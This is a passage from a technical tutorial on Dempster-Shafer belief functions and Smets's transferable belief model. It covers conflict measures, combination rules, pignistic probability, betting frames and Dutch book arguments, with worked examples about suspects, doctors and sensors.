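This answer depends on rewording the forecasts as denials. If rain, snow and hail are the only possibilities, "it will rain" and "it will neither snow nor hail" mean the same thing. Otherwise, only the second allows for sleet. If Alice really means rain and Bob really means hail, they contradict each other, and the new notation doesn't help.

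He, Ma and colleagues (2025) object in *FNBT*, a paper on combining the outputs of separately trained classifiers, that m(∅) doesn't identify the missing answer. In their example, one company's program can recognise two species of iris, setosa and versicolor, another's can recognise versicolor and virginica, and the companies can't share their data. They treat a problem as open-world if one source puts mass on a set that overlaps none of the other source's sets. They then interpret each mass as a denial of the other answers that its source considered. This is the same as adding to each set the answers that its source didn't consider, which is the alternative to Smets's formula for the airplane and rocket sensors.

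With Zadeh's doctors, "meningitis" and "concussion" both become "not a tumour", because each doctor considered only a tumour and one other disease. The combination puts 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion" and only 0.0001 on the tumour, which is much more sensible. The reported results on classification tasks with real data are also better than those of existing methods.

However, the method assumes that a doctor who gives concussion no mass has never thought of it. A doctor who had ruled it out with a scan would report the same masses, and the method would discard the scan's result.

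### Does it measure disagreement?

Even when the list is complete, m(∅) is a questionable measure of how far two sources disagree. Suppose two doctors each give 0.5 to meningitis and 0.5 to concussion. Their opinions are identical, but the conjunctive rule puts 0.5 on the empty set. With five such doctors it puts 0.94 there, and with ten, 0.998. Martin therefore denies that this mass is a true conflict. The rule also never removes mass from the empty set. Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm in the combination of belief functions*, point out that anyone using m(∅) as a warning will therefore find it close to 1 after many combinations, whether or not anything is wrong.

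If the two doctors formed their opinions from separate evidence, and each piece of evidence points to one disease, the 0.5 is the chance that the two pieces point to different diseases. So m(∅) measures how incompatible the evidence is, and two people's evidence can be incompatible even when their overall opinions agree.

Martin proposes conditions for a better measure of conflict. It should lie between 0 and 1, be the same in both directions, be 0 for identical assignments, and be 0 exactly when one assignment is included in the other. His measure multiplies the distance between the assignments by the degree to which neither includes the other. He offers a strict and a loose definition of inclusion. Under the loose one, strangely, a doctor who is certain of meningitis has a conflict of 0 with one who gives it 0.01 and concussion 0.99. This is because the only set the first doctor supports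 is among those the second supports, and the formula ignores how little mass the second gives it. The strict definition gives 0.495, while m(∅) is 0.99, which seems a better description.

New measures of conflict keep appearing. *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) extends the idea to assignments where the order of answers matters, so that "Ann, then Carl" differs from "Carl, then Ann". *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) proposes a score that reflects both how close two assignments are and how unspecific each one is, and weights the sources before applying Dempster's rule. This variety suggests that "conflict" covers several things, such as distance between opinions, incompatible evidence and unreliable sources.

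### Counting events by their contradictions

Contradiction can also be useful information. Smets describes Johan Schubert's method for working out how many events a group of sensors is reporting. For example, a piece of equipment has failed and four sensors report on the cause. Sensors 1 and 2 support component A with masses of 0.7 and 0.8, while sensors 3 and 4 support component B with masses of 0.6 and 0.9. Each sensor leaves the rest of its mass on the whole frame.

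If only one component is broken, all four sensors are reporting the same event, and you should combine their reports. If two are broken, you should split the sensors into two groups and combine reports only within each group.

| Grouping | Conflict within each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1, 2 and 3; 4 | 0.56; 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | 0.42; 0.72 | 1.14 |
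| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 0; 0 | 0 |

The conflict vanishes when sensors 1 and 2 report one broken component and sensors 3 and 4 report another, which is also what common sense suggests. Identical opinions don't conflict here, because each sensor supports only one set and so can't contradict itself.

Low conflict alone can't settle the number of events, since four groups of one sensor each would have no conflict either. You therefore need to prefer fewer groups and decide how much contradiction to tolerate. Smets says the tolerable level can come from analysing the conflict already present in the assignments. He also mentions that measures such as chi-square could serve the same purpose in probability theory, but he knew of no comparison. Smets's list of his own publications includes a 2001 paper with A. Ayoun that uses m(∅) to match sensors to targets.

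### What to do when the conflict is large

Smets advises that the larger m(∅) is, the more seriously you should reconsider your evidence, and he sees no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable conflict. He says that deciding which piece of evidence to doubt requires information from outside the model. In Zadeh's example of the doctors, the result differs greatly depending on which piece you doubt.

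| What you do | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the mass on the empty set | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
| Normalise | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Add the diseases each doctor left out | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion" |
| Discount each doctor by 0.1, then normalise | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 on Ω |
| Move the conflict to Ω | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on Ω |
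| Move each conflict to the union of the two sets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0198 on the other two pairs |
| Return each conflict to the sets that caused it | 0.49985 | 0.49985 | 0.0003 | none |

The list of answers is worth checking first, because the other remedies can't reveal a missing answer. Extending the list takes little work, but it makes betting probabilities depend on how many answers you add. It doesn't help when the sources contradict each other, as the witness and the informer do.

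Discounting suits a conflict that comes from an unreliable source. Even a small doubt about each doctor reduces belief in the tumour from certainty to 0.01. But the result depends on the reliabilities you use, and often there is no track record to estimate them from. Martin suggests estimating a source's reliability from its conflict with the others, as (1 − conflict^λ)^(1/λ), where you choose the positive number λ. For a conflict of 0.35, the reliability is 0.94 if λ = 2 and 0.17 if λ = ½, the two values he uses as illustrations. The method also assigns a lower reliability to a source that disagrees with the majority, though that source may be the only one that is right.

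Questioning whether the evidence is distinct helps when the conflict comes from sources that share information. If the two doctors who each gave 0.5 to meningitis and 0.5 to concussion had read the same report, you should keep their common opinion instead of combining it with itself. Averaging the two assignments does this, and so does the cautious rule, but only for assignments with some mass on the whole frame. Neither resolves disagreement in general. For example, the cautious rule still leaves 0.35 on the empty set for the witness and the informer, who support different sets.

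Normalising is right if you are sure that the list of possible answers is complete and the evidence is reliable. In the theory of hints it is ordinary conditional probability, since contradictory interpretations can't be true together. It changes little when the conflict is small, but when the conflict is large, as in Zadeh's example, the answer rests on a tiny part of the evidence, and any report of it should at least include m(∅).

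The rules in the last three rows of the table move the conflicting mass to other sets. Yager's rule of 1987 treats conflict as ignorance and moves it to the whole frame. This is cautious, but it loses the doctors' agreement that a tumour was unlikely, because the tumour's plausibility is now 1. Dubois and Prade's rule of 1988 moves each conflicting product to the union of the two sets that produced it, assuming that one of the two sources is right. It keeps the agreement about the tumour and seems the best of the three when one of the two doctors must be wrong. Martin's preferred rule, PCR6, returns each conflicting product to the sets that produced it, in proportion to their masses. It gives a definite answer, although the doctors' evidence doesn't justify an exact split between meningitis and concussion.

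Unlike the conjunctive rule, all three rules give results that depend on the order of combination. In the case of Ann, Ben and Carl, if you use Dubois and Prade's rule to combine the witness with the hair and then add the informer, {Ann, Carl} gets 0.30 and Ω gets 0.20. If you combine the hair with the informer and then add the witness, {Ann, Carl} gets 0.09 and Ω gets 0.41. You can avoid this by combining all the sources at once, but then you must keep every original assignment and start again whenever a new source appears. The conjunctive rule needs only the current masses, including the one on the empty set.

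## Turning belief into a probability for a decision

After combining the evidence from the witness, the hair and the informer, you have masses on five sets of suspects and 0.35 on the empty set. Suppose the police have one free team and ask you which suspect it should follow tonight. You have to weigh how likely each suspect is to be the killer against what you would lose by following the wrong one. In Smets's model, you do this by first turning your masses into a probability.

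### Why only the bet needs a probability

Smets accepts the standard Bayesian argument about betting. Suppose each suspect has a ticket that pays 1 if that suspect is the killer, and you must set a price for each ticket and buy or sell at that price. If you used your beliefs after the witness and the hair as prices, you would sell Carl's ticket for 0.42 and give away Ann's and Ben's. Anyone could then get all three tickets for 0.42 and collect 1, whoever the killer was. You can avoid such sure losses only if your prices obey the rules of probability.

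*Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets, 2013; written around 1990) accepts the result about prices but not the usual Bayesian conclusion that your degrees of belief are probabilities too. The argument concerns the prices you quote when you have to bet, and doesn't show what you derived them from or what form your opinion had before anyone offered you a bet. You can have an opinion about a murder for years and never act on it. Smets's agent therefore uses a probability only to find the option with the highest expected utility.

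The Bayesian argument does have a gap, but by using it Smets loses the simplest way of measuring belief. A Bayesian can ask for your price on "a man did it" and take the answer as your degree of belief. Smets instead varies the set of bets on offer, as with the expert's ticket prices.

In the first murder case, a mass of 0.7 lies on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on all three suspects. With one ticket per suspect, the price of a bet that a man did it is 0.90. If a bookmaker instead sells separate tickets on ten different accounts of how Mary did it, the 0.3 spreads evenly over twelve alternatives, ten of which involve Mary, and the price drops to 0.75. As the number of accounts grows, the price approaches 0.70, which is your belief that a man did it. If the bookmaker divides up the men's alternatives instead, the price approaches 1, which is the plausibility that a man did it. A Bayesian who started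 with even odds between a man and a woman would say 0.85 however the bookmaker divided the tickets.

Smets went further and wrote that the betting probabilities from all possible lists of bets make up all the probabilities between belief and plausibility. The review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) reports that they make up only some of them. Denœux is right, because a new list divides every mass in the same proportions. For example, one probability between the bounds gives Phil all of the 0.7 on the pair Phil and Tom, and gives Tom all of the 0.3 on the whole frame. No list can produce this, since a list that favours Phil that heavily within the pair also favours him over Tom within the whole frame. The limits for a single statement stay the same, and they are enough to recover a belief.

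### Where the formula comes from

The pignistic probability of an answer x is

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / (|A| × (1 − m(∅))), summed over all non-empty sets A that contain x,

where |A| is the number of answers in A. The factor 1 − m(∅) rescales the equal shares to make up for any mass on the empty set.

Smets derives this from an example about buying a drink. Two friends, here called Gail and Jim, toss a fair coin, and the winner will visit you tonight. You can buy only one drink (coke, wine or beer), and you want it to be the one your visitor would like. You are sure Gail will want coke or wine but have no idea which, so m({coke, wine}) = 1. Your beliefs about Jim's choice are m({beer}) = 0.4 and m({coke, wine, beer}) = 0.6.

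You can work out a betting probability for each friend and then average the two, because the coin is fair.

| | Coke | Wine | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Gail comes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| If Jim comes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Or you can average the masses first, which gives your belief about the visitor: 0.5 on {coke, wine}, 0.2 on {beer} and 0.3 on all three drinks. Coke then gets 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, wine gets the same, and beer gets 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Smets requires the two routes to agree for any two opinions and any chance α of the first. This is the *linearity axiom*:

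BetP from αm₁ + (1 − α)m₂ = α × (BetP from m₁) + (1 − α) × (BetP from m₂).

He adds two axioms that he considers hard to dispute. *Anonymity* means that relabelling the answers does not change their probabilities. The *impossible event axiom* gives anything impossible a probability of zero.

The formula follows in three steps:

1. Any assignment without conflict is a mixture of simple ones, each with its whole unit of mass on one set. By linearity, you only need to know how to bet in the simple cases.
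2. If all the mass lies on a set A, the answers outside A are impossible and get zero.
3. Swapping two members of A leaves that assignment as it was, so by anonymity they have equal probabilities, and each member gets 1/|A|.

With conflict, you have to normalise each opinion before you mix them, since otherwise the two routes can disagree.

Smets's first derivation was more general. It started from any measure of belief that never gives a set less than any of its subsets, so it also covers lower probabilities that aren't belief functions. The result is the *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. If the suspects join a group one at a time in a random order, each suspect's pignistic probability is the average rise in your belief that the killer is in the group when that suspect joins. After the witness and the hair, Carl adds 0.42 if he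 comes first, 0.60 if he joins Ann, 0.70 if he joins Ben, and 1 if he comes last. The average over all orders is 0.69.

Critics did not find linearity compelling as an axiom, but in 2005 Smets argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must also accept linearity. In the drinks example, the value of buying coke is half its expected utility if Gail comes plus half its expected utility if Jim comes, which equals its expected utility under the averaged probabilities. If you used any other probabilities for the visitor, the two calculations would recommend different drinks for some set of utilities.

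Denœux calls the full argument complex and thinks it needs a critical re-examination. At least one premise is disputable, namely that in each case the agent bets with a single probability that depends only on the agent's masses. Expected utility also doesn't explain why the shares are equal. A rule that always gave two thirds of a pair's mass to the member that comes first alphabetically would also be linear, and only anonymity excludes it.

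### From masses to a choice

After the witness and the hair, you have 0.42 on {Carl}, 0.28 on {Ben, Carl}, 0.18 on {Ann, Carl} and 0.12 on the whole frame. You split each of these equally among the suspects in its set, so Carl gets 0.42 + 0.14 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.69, Ben gets 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18, and Ann gets 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. When you add the informer's evidence, you also divide by 0.65, and the probabilities become about 0.53 for Carl, 0.14 for Ben and 0.33 for Ann.

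If following the right suspect is worth the same whoever it is, you send the team after Carl. But if Ann has a plane ticket and letting her escape would be twice as bad as letting Carl escape, the expected loss from ignoring her is 2 × 0.33 = 0.66, against 0.53 for Carl, so you follow Ann.

*A Belief-Function Based Decision Support System* (Xu, Hsia and Smets 2013, originally 1993) describes a program built on this scheme. In its example, radioactive material is leaking into a river from one of seven known dumps or from an unknown site. Experts supply masses for how contamination would spread from each place. The program combines the masses, turns them into betting probabilities and compares the costs of digging. For instance, digging at dump b costs $60,000, plus $300,000 for the delay if the leak is at dump a.

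The program also calculates which tests are worth paying for. For each possible result of a test, it revises the masses, computes new betting probabilities and finds the best action. It then averages the values of these actions, weighted by the betting probabilities of the results, and subtracts the cost of the test. In the example, the best first step is a $1,000 test at one point on the river. If that test is positive, the program recommends digging at none of the known dumps, because the leak must be further upstream.

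The calculation mixes the two levels. As in the three prisoners case, the new betting probabilities need not average to the old ones, and an agent whose prices shift this way may lose money over a series of bets.

### The betting frame

A pignistic probability depends on the list of alternatives as well as on the masses. Smets illustrates this with a guard in a power plant who finds two unfamiliar alarms on. According to the manual, the first alarm means that circuit C is in state C₁ or C₂, and the second means that circuit D is in state D₁, D₂ or D₃. The guard knows nothing else about either circuit, so his belief about each is vacuous, and he would bet on C₁ with probability 1/2 and on D₁ with probability 1/3. He then reads on the next page that C is in state C₁ exactly when D is in state D₁.

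C₁ and D₁ have become the same event, so a Bayesian guard must now change one of his two probabilities, but he has no information about which to change. In the transferable belief model, the beliefs in C₁ and D₁ are both 0, so Smets's requirement that equivalent statements have equal beliefs still holds. The betting probabilities can stay at 1/2 and 1/3 because they belong to different betting frames.

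The guard still needs a single probability to act. Smets defines the *betting frame* as the set of alternatives on which you can place separate stakes. If two alternatives must always carry the same stake, they count as one. This definition deals with a familiar objection to equal probabilities. Denœux illustrates the objection with an investor who has no idea which of three economic scenarios will occur. Stock K pays 49, 70 or 2, and stock L pays 22, 76 or 25. With equal probabilities, the averages are 40.3 and 41, so the investor chooses L.

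Splitting the first scenario into "with life on Mars" and "without life on Mars" gives four cases. K averages 42.5 over them and L averages 36.25, so K becomes the better choice. If the investor then learned that Mars is lifeless, they would switch back to L. This cannot happen under Smets's definition, which counts the two cases as one because each stock pays the same whether or not there is life on Mars.

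The definition also gives the guard a clear answer in simple cases. Suppose he only has to decide whether to evacuate, and should do so if the probability of D₁ is above 0.4. The difference between D₂ and D₃ doesn't affect this choice, so they count as one state, D₁ gets probability 1/2, and he evacuates. If he could also send out a repair crew, with one toolkit for D₂ and another for D₃, the difference would matter. The three states would then be counted separately, the probability of D₁ would fall to 1/3, and he would stay. Having the toolkits changes his decision about evacuating even though they are not evidence about the state of the circuit.

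This problem can arise without total ignorance. After the evidence from the witness and the hair, Ben is more probable than Ann, by 0.18 to 0.13. If the police would act differently depending on whether Ann had a helper, you need to list "Ann alone" and "Ann with a helper" separately. Ann's total then rises to 0.18 and Ben's falls to 0.17, so Ann becomes more probable than Ben.

Critics say that Smets has brought back the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives you cannot tell apart. He does not deny it, and in the first derivation he calls the result a generalised principle of insufficient reason. His version is more limited because it divides equally only the mass that the evidence left undivided, so no list of alternatives can push Carl's probability below 0.42. The agent also discards the equal shares after the decision, so they do not affect how it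 handles the next piece of evidence.

These limits help an agent who has a lot of evidence, or who will learn more later. Someone who must act now and knows almost nothing is no better off than with the original principle. Denœux calls the choice of betting frame a critical design issue that people often overlook, and says the basis for choosing one is not always clear.

### A probability that agrees with Dempster's rule

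Voorbraak suggested a different conversion, the *plausibility transformation*, in 1989, and *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models* (Cobb and Shenoy, 2003) argues for it at length. It takes the plausibility of each single answer and rescales these numbers to sum to one. After the evidence from the witness and the hair, the plausibilities are 1 for Carl, 0.40 for Ben and 0.30 for Ann. They add up to 1.70, so the probabilities are 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18.

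| | BetP, witness and hair | BetP, informer added | Plausibility transformation, witness and hair | Plausibility transformation, informer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Ann | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Its main advantage is that it gives the same probabilities whether you transform the masses before or after combining them with Dempster's rule. The informer's evidence alone puts 0.5 on Ann and 0.5 on the whole frame, which the plausibility transformation turns into 0.50 for Ann and 0.25 for each man. If you multiply these by the probabilities from the witness and the hair, suspect by suspect, and rescale, you get 0.50 for Carl, 0.20 for Ben and 0.30 for Ann. These match the last column, where the masses are combined first.

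With BetP, the informer's evidence alone gives 0.67 for Ann and 0.17 for each man. Multiplying and rescaling gives about 0.50, 0.13 and 0.37, but combining the masses before applying BetP gives 0.53, 0.14 and 0.33. Cobb and Shenoy conclude that BetP conflicts with Dempster's rule. They also reject Smets's use of betting prices to explain what masses mean, because it relies on BetP. They repeat the case against BetP in a later article, *On the plausibility transformation method for translating belief function models*.

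The discrepancy matters if you want to replace a belief function model with an equivalent probability model and continue reasoning in that model, as Cobb and Shenoy do. It doesn't arise for Smets's agent, who never multiplies betting probabilities together.

The plausibility transformation, for its part, conflicts with mixtures. In the drinks example, it gives beer a probability of 0.227 if you transform your opinion of each friend and then average the results, but 0.238 if you average the masses first. An agent using it would therefore violate the linearity requirement that Smets derived from expected utility.

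In the Mr Jones case, a fair coin decided between Mary and the two men. Each assassin has a plausibility of 0.5, so the plausibility transformation gives each of them 1/3. Someone betting with these probabilities would sell a ticket on Mary for 0.33, although the coin gave her a chance of 0.5. BetP gives her 0.5, and it always lies between belief and plausibility. Cobb and Shenoy reply that this property matters only if belief and plausibility are bounds on a true probability, an interpretation that doesn't fit Dempster's rule. They are right in general, but here the chance from the coin is known, and a decision rule should respect it.

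The 1/3 arises because combining your masses with an even prior over the assassins gives the same numbers. The plausibility transformation therefore also assumes indifference and, like BetP, depends on the list. If you split Ann into "alone" and "with a helper", her probability rises from 0.18 to 0.30.

*Plato's Cave in the Dempster-Shafer land*, a 2017 paper, uses the plausibility transformation for updates (what a new piece of evidence contributes) and BetP for the opinion you hold after taking everything into account. This division seems sensible, because Bayesians also distinguish between the likelihoods that come from evidence and the probabilities used for betting. Denœux knew of no argument for using the plausibility transformation to make decisions.

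### Deciding from belief and plausibility directly

Every conversion to a probability loses information. Cobb and Shenoy give three assignments over three answers: all the mass on the whole frame, a third on each answer, and half on the frame with a sixth on each answer. Both transformations give 1/3 to every answer in all three cases, so an agent who knows the answers are equally likely makes the same bets as one who knows nothing.

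Most people don't behave like this. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability distribution can explain both preferences. The masses are 1/3 on red and 2/3 on {black, yellow}, so BetP makes the bets in each pair equally good. Ranking the bets by belief instead matches people's preferences, since red has a belief of 1/3 and black 0, while "black or yellow" has 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3.

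The simplest rules of this kind take the worst or the best payoff within each set with mass and average over the sets. Suppose the investor assigns a mass of 0.4 to the first scenario, 0.2 to "first or second", 0.1 to the third and 0.3 to the set of all three. Stock J pays 37, 25 and 23 in the three scenarios, respectively.

| Stock | Worst payoff in each set | Equal shares (BetP) | Best payoff in each set |
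|---|---|---|---|
| J | 29.0 | 31.8 | 35.6 |
| K | 30.2 | 43.8 | 54.8 |
| L | 22.3 | 33.4 | 49.3 |

K is best in every column. If K is not for sale, a cautious investor buys J, while one who uses the pignistic probability buys L. The *Hurwicz criterion* weights the worst payoff by a pessimism index α and the best by 1 − α. With these masses, J ranks above L if α is above 0.67.

Strat (1990), in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions*, defends adding a number, α, which he reads as the probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly for you. He points out that when information is insufficient, no theory can recommend an action without further assumptions. Using α at least makes the assumption explicit, whereas with BetP it is implicit in the betting frame. But the user has to find a value for α. Denœux mentions a method that computes it from how unspecific the masses are, though he considers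 the method weakly justified.

The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray gave the most systematic argument for rules of this type. He extended the standard axioms of expected utility to options described by masses on sets of payoffs. The value of an option is then a weighted sum, Σ m(A) U(A), where U(A) is the value of knowing only that your payoff will be in A. BetP fits this form, with U(A) as the average payoff in A, and so do the worst-case and Hurwicz rules. Jaffray and Smets therefore agree on how to value mixtures and differ only about U(A).

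Jaffray's dominance axiom decides that question. If the worst payoff in A is at least as good as the worst in B, and the best in A at least as good as the best in B, you should like A at least as much. Suppose you know only that one option pays 0, 10 or 100 and another pays 0, 90 or 100. Equal shares make them worth 36.7 and 63.3. By the axiom they are equally good, because they have the same worst and the same best payoff. Jaffray justifies this by describing situations in which the option that looks worse never does worse:

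| Situation | Pays 0, 10 or 100 | Pays 0, 90 or 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |

You can arrange the payoffs the other way round just as easily, so neither option should beat the other.

Denœux concludes that anyone who accepts the axiom must reject the pignistic rule. This holds if the agent divides mass equally among payoffs. If it divides mass among situations instead, the options in the table have values of 52.5 and 47.5, and the one that never does worse ranks higher. Maximising expected utility with one probability over the situations can never rank an option below another that does no better in any of them. Smets's definition of the betting frame suggests dividing mass among situations, since you place stakes on alternatives rather than payoffs. However, two options with the same masses on the same payoffs can then have different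 values, which Jaffray's approach rules out.

Shafer's decision method uses neither utilities nor a betting probability. You list your goals and give each a weight w. For each goal, an action scores w × (bel + pl), where bel is your degree of belief that the action achieves the goal and pl is how plausible you find that. Denœux applies the method to classification, and his scheme also fits a detective who has to name one or more suspects. Naming a group that contains the killer has weight 2, while doing so with at most two names and doing so with only one name each have weight 1.

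With only the witness's evidence, naming Carl scores (0 + 1) × 4 = 4, naming Ben and Carl scores (0.7 + 1) × 3 = 5.1, and naming all three scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the detective names the pair. After the hair evidence is added, naming Carl alone scores (0.42 + 1) × 4 = 5.68, while the pair still scores 5.1, so the detective names Carl. This method uses neither an equal split nor a pessimism index, but giving belief and plausibility equal weight is itself a choice, much like setting α to one half.

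Other rules can leave the choice undecided. One compares options under every probability between belief and plausibility, and discards an option only if some other option does better under all of them. In the stock example it discards L, because K always does better, and keeps J and K. This rule suits an investor who believes that an unknown probability exists. A user of Smets's model doesn't believe this, and Denœux asks whether such rules could be rebuilt on the betting probabilities from all possible lists.

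Researchers have more recently looked for foundations as strong as those of Bayesian decision theory. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had a probability and a utility function. Denœux reports that axioms by Zhou and colleagues lead in the same way to a unique belief function and a decision rule of Jaffray's type, and he considers this the closest counterpart to Savage's theorem so far. He also notes that neither Jaffray's axioms nor Smets's rely on Dempster's rule, although the rule is fundamental to the theory. A newer utility theory includes the rule in its axioms. It gives each option an interval of utilities instead of a single value, so it leaves some pairs of options unranked. An agent who must choose between them still needs something like a pessimism index or a betting frame.

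## Whether the user of the model can be made to lose for sure

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that someone accepts as fair one by one, but that together lose money whatever happens. Smets's agent turns its masses into a probability to avoid a Dutch book. This works when the agent places all its bets at once. It may not work when the agent bets, learns something and bets again, because the new betting probabilities come from the revised masses and may not be consistent with the old ones.

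The three prisoners are the simplest example. The guard can only name Bob or Carl, and either answer raises the betting probability that Art is the victim from 1/3 to 1/2. Suppose a visitor who uses the model sells, for 1/3, a ticket that pays 1 if Art is the victim, then buys an identical ticket for 1/2 after the guard answers. The two tickets cancel out, so the visitor loses 1/6 whoever the victim is.

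### Bets placed at one moment

The pignistic price of a ticket is its average payoff under BetP. A bet at that price has an average gain of zero, and so does any collection of such bets. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative average gain, so no such collection exists.

This proof assumes that a single probability underlies all the prices, but Smets's agent has one only while it uses a single betting frame. The power-plant guard, whose case Zhou and Feng revisit, prices C₁ at 1/2 on one frame and D₁ at 1/3 on another, although he knows they are the same event. If he buys a ticket on C₁ and sells one on D₁ at those prices, he loses 1/6 whether or not the event occurs.

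Smets's definition of the betting frame prevents this when both tickets are on sale together. The guard then has three alternatives to bet on, and he prices C₁ at 1/3 too. But the definition doesn't help if someone sells him the C₁ ticket today and returns with the D₁ ticket tomorrow. He has learned nothing about the circuits overnight, and only the list of bets has changed. To avoid the loss, he would have to know today which bets he will be offered tomorrow.

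### Bets before and after an alibi

The Mr Jones case adds new evidence, Peter's alibi. For illustration, the prices before the alibi are 1/2 for Mary and 1/4 each for Peter and Paul. A ticket on Mary that the seller refunds if Peter did it has a fair price of 2/3, because Mary is twice as probable as Paul.

The agent cannot choose another price for the refundable ticket, because it can build that ticket from ordinary ones. A ticket on Mary costs 1/2, and a ticket that pays 2/3 if Peter did it costs 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. Together they cost 2/3, and they pay 1 if Mary did it, 2/3 if Peter did and nothing if Paul did.

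Once the agent learns that Peter is innocent, it prices a bet on Mary at 1/2. A bookmaker who knows this in advance can offer three bets, each fair by the agent's prices at the time.

| Bet | Mary did it | Paul did it | Peter did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: buy the refundable ticket on Mary for 2/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Before: a side bet that Peter is innocent | +1/24 | +1/24 | −1/8 |
| After Peter's alibi: sell a ticket on Mary for 1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 | no bet |
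| Total | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

The side bet is fair because 3/4 × 1/24 = 1/4 × 1/8, so it only spreads the loss over the two cases. Without it, the agent would lose 1/6 if Peter is innocent and nothing if he is guilty.

The agent can't avoid the sure loss by choosing a different betting frame. The coin put a mass of 0.5 on Mary alone, so her price is 1/2 before and after the alibi in any frame. Peter's price p depends on how finely the frame divides the half assigned to the men, and the sure loss is p/2. The loss is zero only if p = 0, which amounts to assuming that Big Boss would never have used Peter.

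### What the agent expects to learn

The bookmaker's scheme assumes that the agent will learn whether Peter did it and, if he didn't, will learn nothing more than that. Other arrangements give different results.

Catonini and Lanzani (2022) study an agent who is offered a bet after every discovery. The agent is safe from sure loss exactly when it gets each new probability from the previous one by Bayes' rule, even if its probabilities for the discoveries are wrong. Its prices before the news are then a weighted average of the prices that may follow. In the scheme above, the prices for Mary, Peter and Paul become (1/2, 0, 1/2) if Peter is innocent and (0, 1, 0) if he is guilty. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, these average to (3/8, 1/4, 3/8), but the agent started from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

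Now suppose the agent knows that the police will clear one innocent man. If they clear Peter, the prices become (1/2, 0, 1/2), and if they clear Paul, (1/2, 1/2, 0). The average with equal weights is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the same as the agent's starting prices. The bookmaker therefore has nothing to exploit, even though the agent has the same masses on the killers as before, uses the same rule and hears the same words, "Peter is innocent".

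The difference lies in how much of each set the news removes. Conditioning the masses and conditioning the betting probabilities give the same result if the news removes the same proportion of members from every set it doesn't eliminate entirely. When the police will clear one man, each case specifies the killer and the man cleared. Mary's mass and the men's mass each cover two cases, and the news removes one from each. When the agent instead learns only whether Peter did it, the news that he didn't removes half of the men's set and none of Mary's.

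A third possibility is that Peter may or may not turn out to have an alibi. The agent can include this in the betting frame by listing each killer with and without an alibi for Peter. This gives five cases, because Peter cannot be the killer and have an alibi. BetP gives 1/4 to Mary with the alibi and 1/6 to Paul with it, so the ticket on Mary that is refunded if no alibi appears costs 3/5. If an alibi does appear, the price of a ticket on Mary becomes 1/2, and the bookmaker can still guarantee the agent a loss of 1/24. Listing the alibi in advance only makes the loss smaller.

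If the alibi comes as a complete surprise, nobody could have arranged the earlier bets around it, and there is no Dutch book.

### Snow's attack and Smets's defence

Paul Snow published the attack as *The vulnerability of the transferable belief model to Dutch books* (1998). The computer scientist Simon Parsons discussed Snow's work in a book, and his list of corrections quotes a letter he then received from Smets, which said that the problem had "already been described and solved" in Smets's 1993 paper, *No Dutch Book can be built against the TBM*. In the rest of that title, Smets concedes that the model doesn't update by Bayes' rule. His list of publications describes the paper as solving the problem of successive decisions, and elsewhere he says that it examines what happens to the pignistic transformation in that setting. These descriptions suggest that he kept Dempster's conditioning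 and changed how the agent sets its prices.

There are two ways to change the prices in the Mr Jones case so that the ones before and after the alibi fit together.

| Method | Mary before | Peter before | Paul before | Mary after the alibi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetP at both times | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Change the later price | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Change the earlier prices | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

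The agent changes the later price by conditioning its first betting probabilities instead of computing new ones from the masses. No bookmaker can then exploit the agent. But it now has to remember the even split between Peter and Paul, which was supposed to serve one decision and then be discarded. It also makes the same decisions as a Bayesian who started with that split, so the separate credal level no longer has a purpose.

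The agent changes the earlier prices, starting with the question of whether Peter did it. Mary's mass counts against him and the men's mass is undecided, so his price is 1/4. The agent divides the other 3/4 equally between Mary and Paul, because it will price them equally if Peter has an alibi. This prevents a sure loss and keeps Dempster's conditioning.

The agent avoids the sure loss by pricing Mary at 3/8, although a fair coin gave her a chance of 1/2 and the agent's own belief in her guilt is 0.5. Anyone who buys tickets on Mary at 3/8 gains 1/8 per ticket on average, so the agent has exchanged a sure loss of 1/8 for an average loss of 1/8. The same happens in the prisoners' case. A visitor who prices Art at 1/2 from the start, to match the later price, will pay 1/2 for a ticket with a known 1/3 chance of winning, and so loses 1/6 on average.

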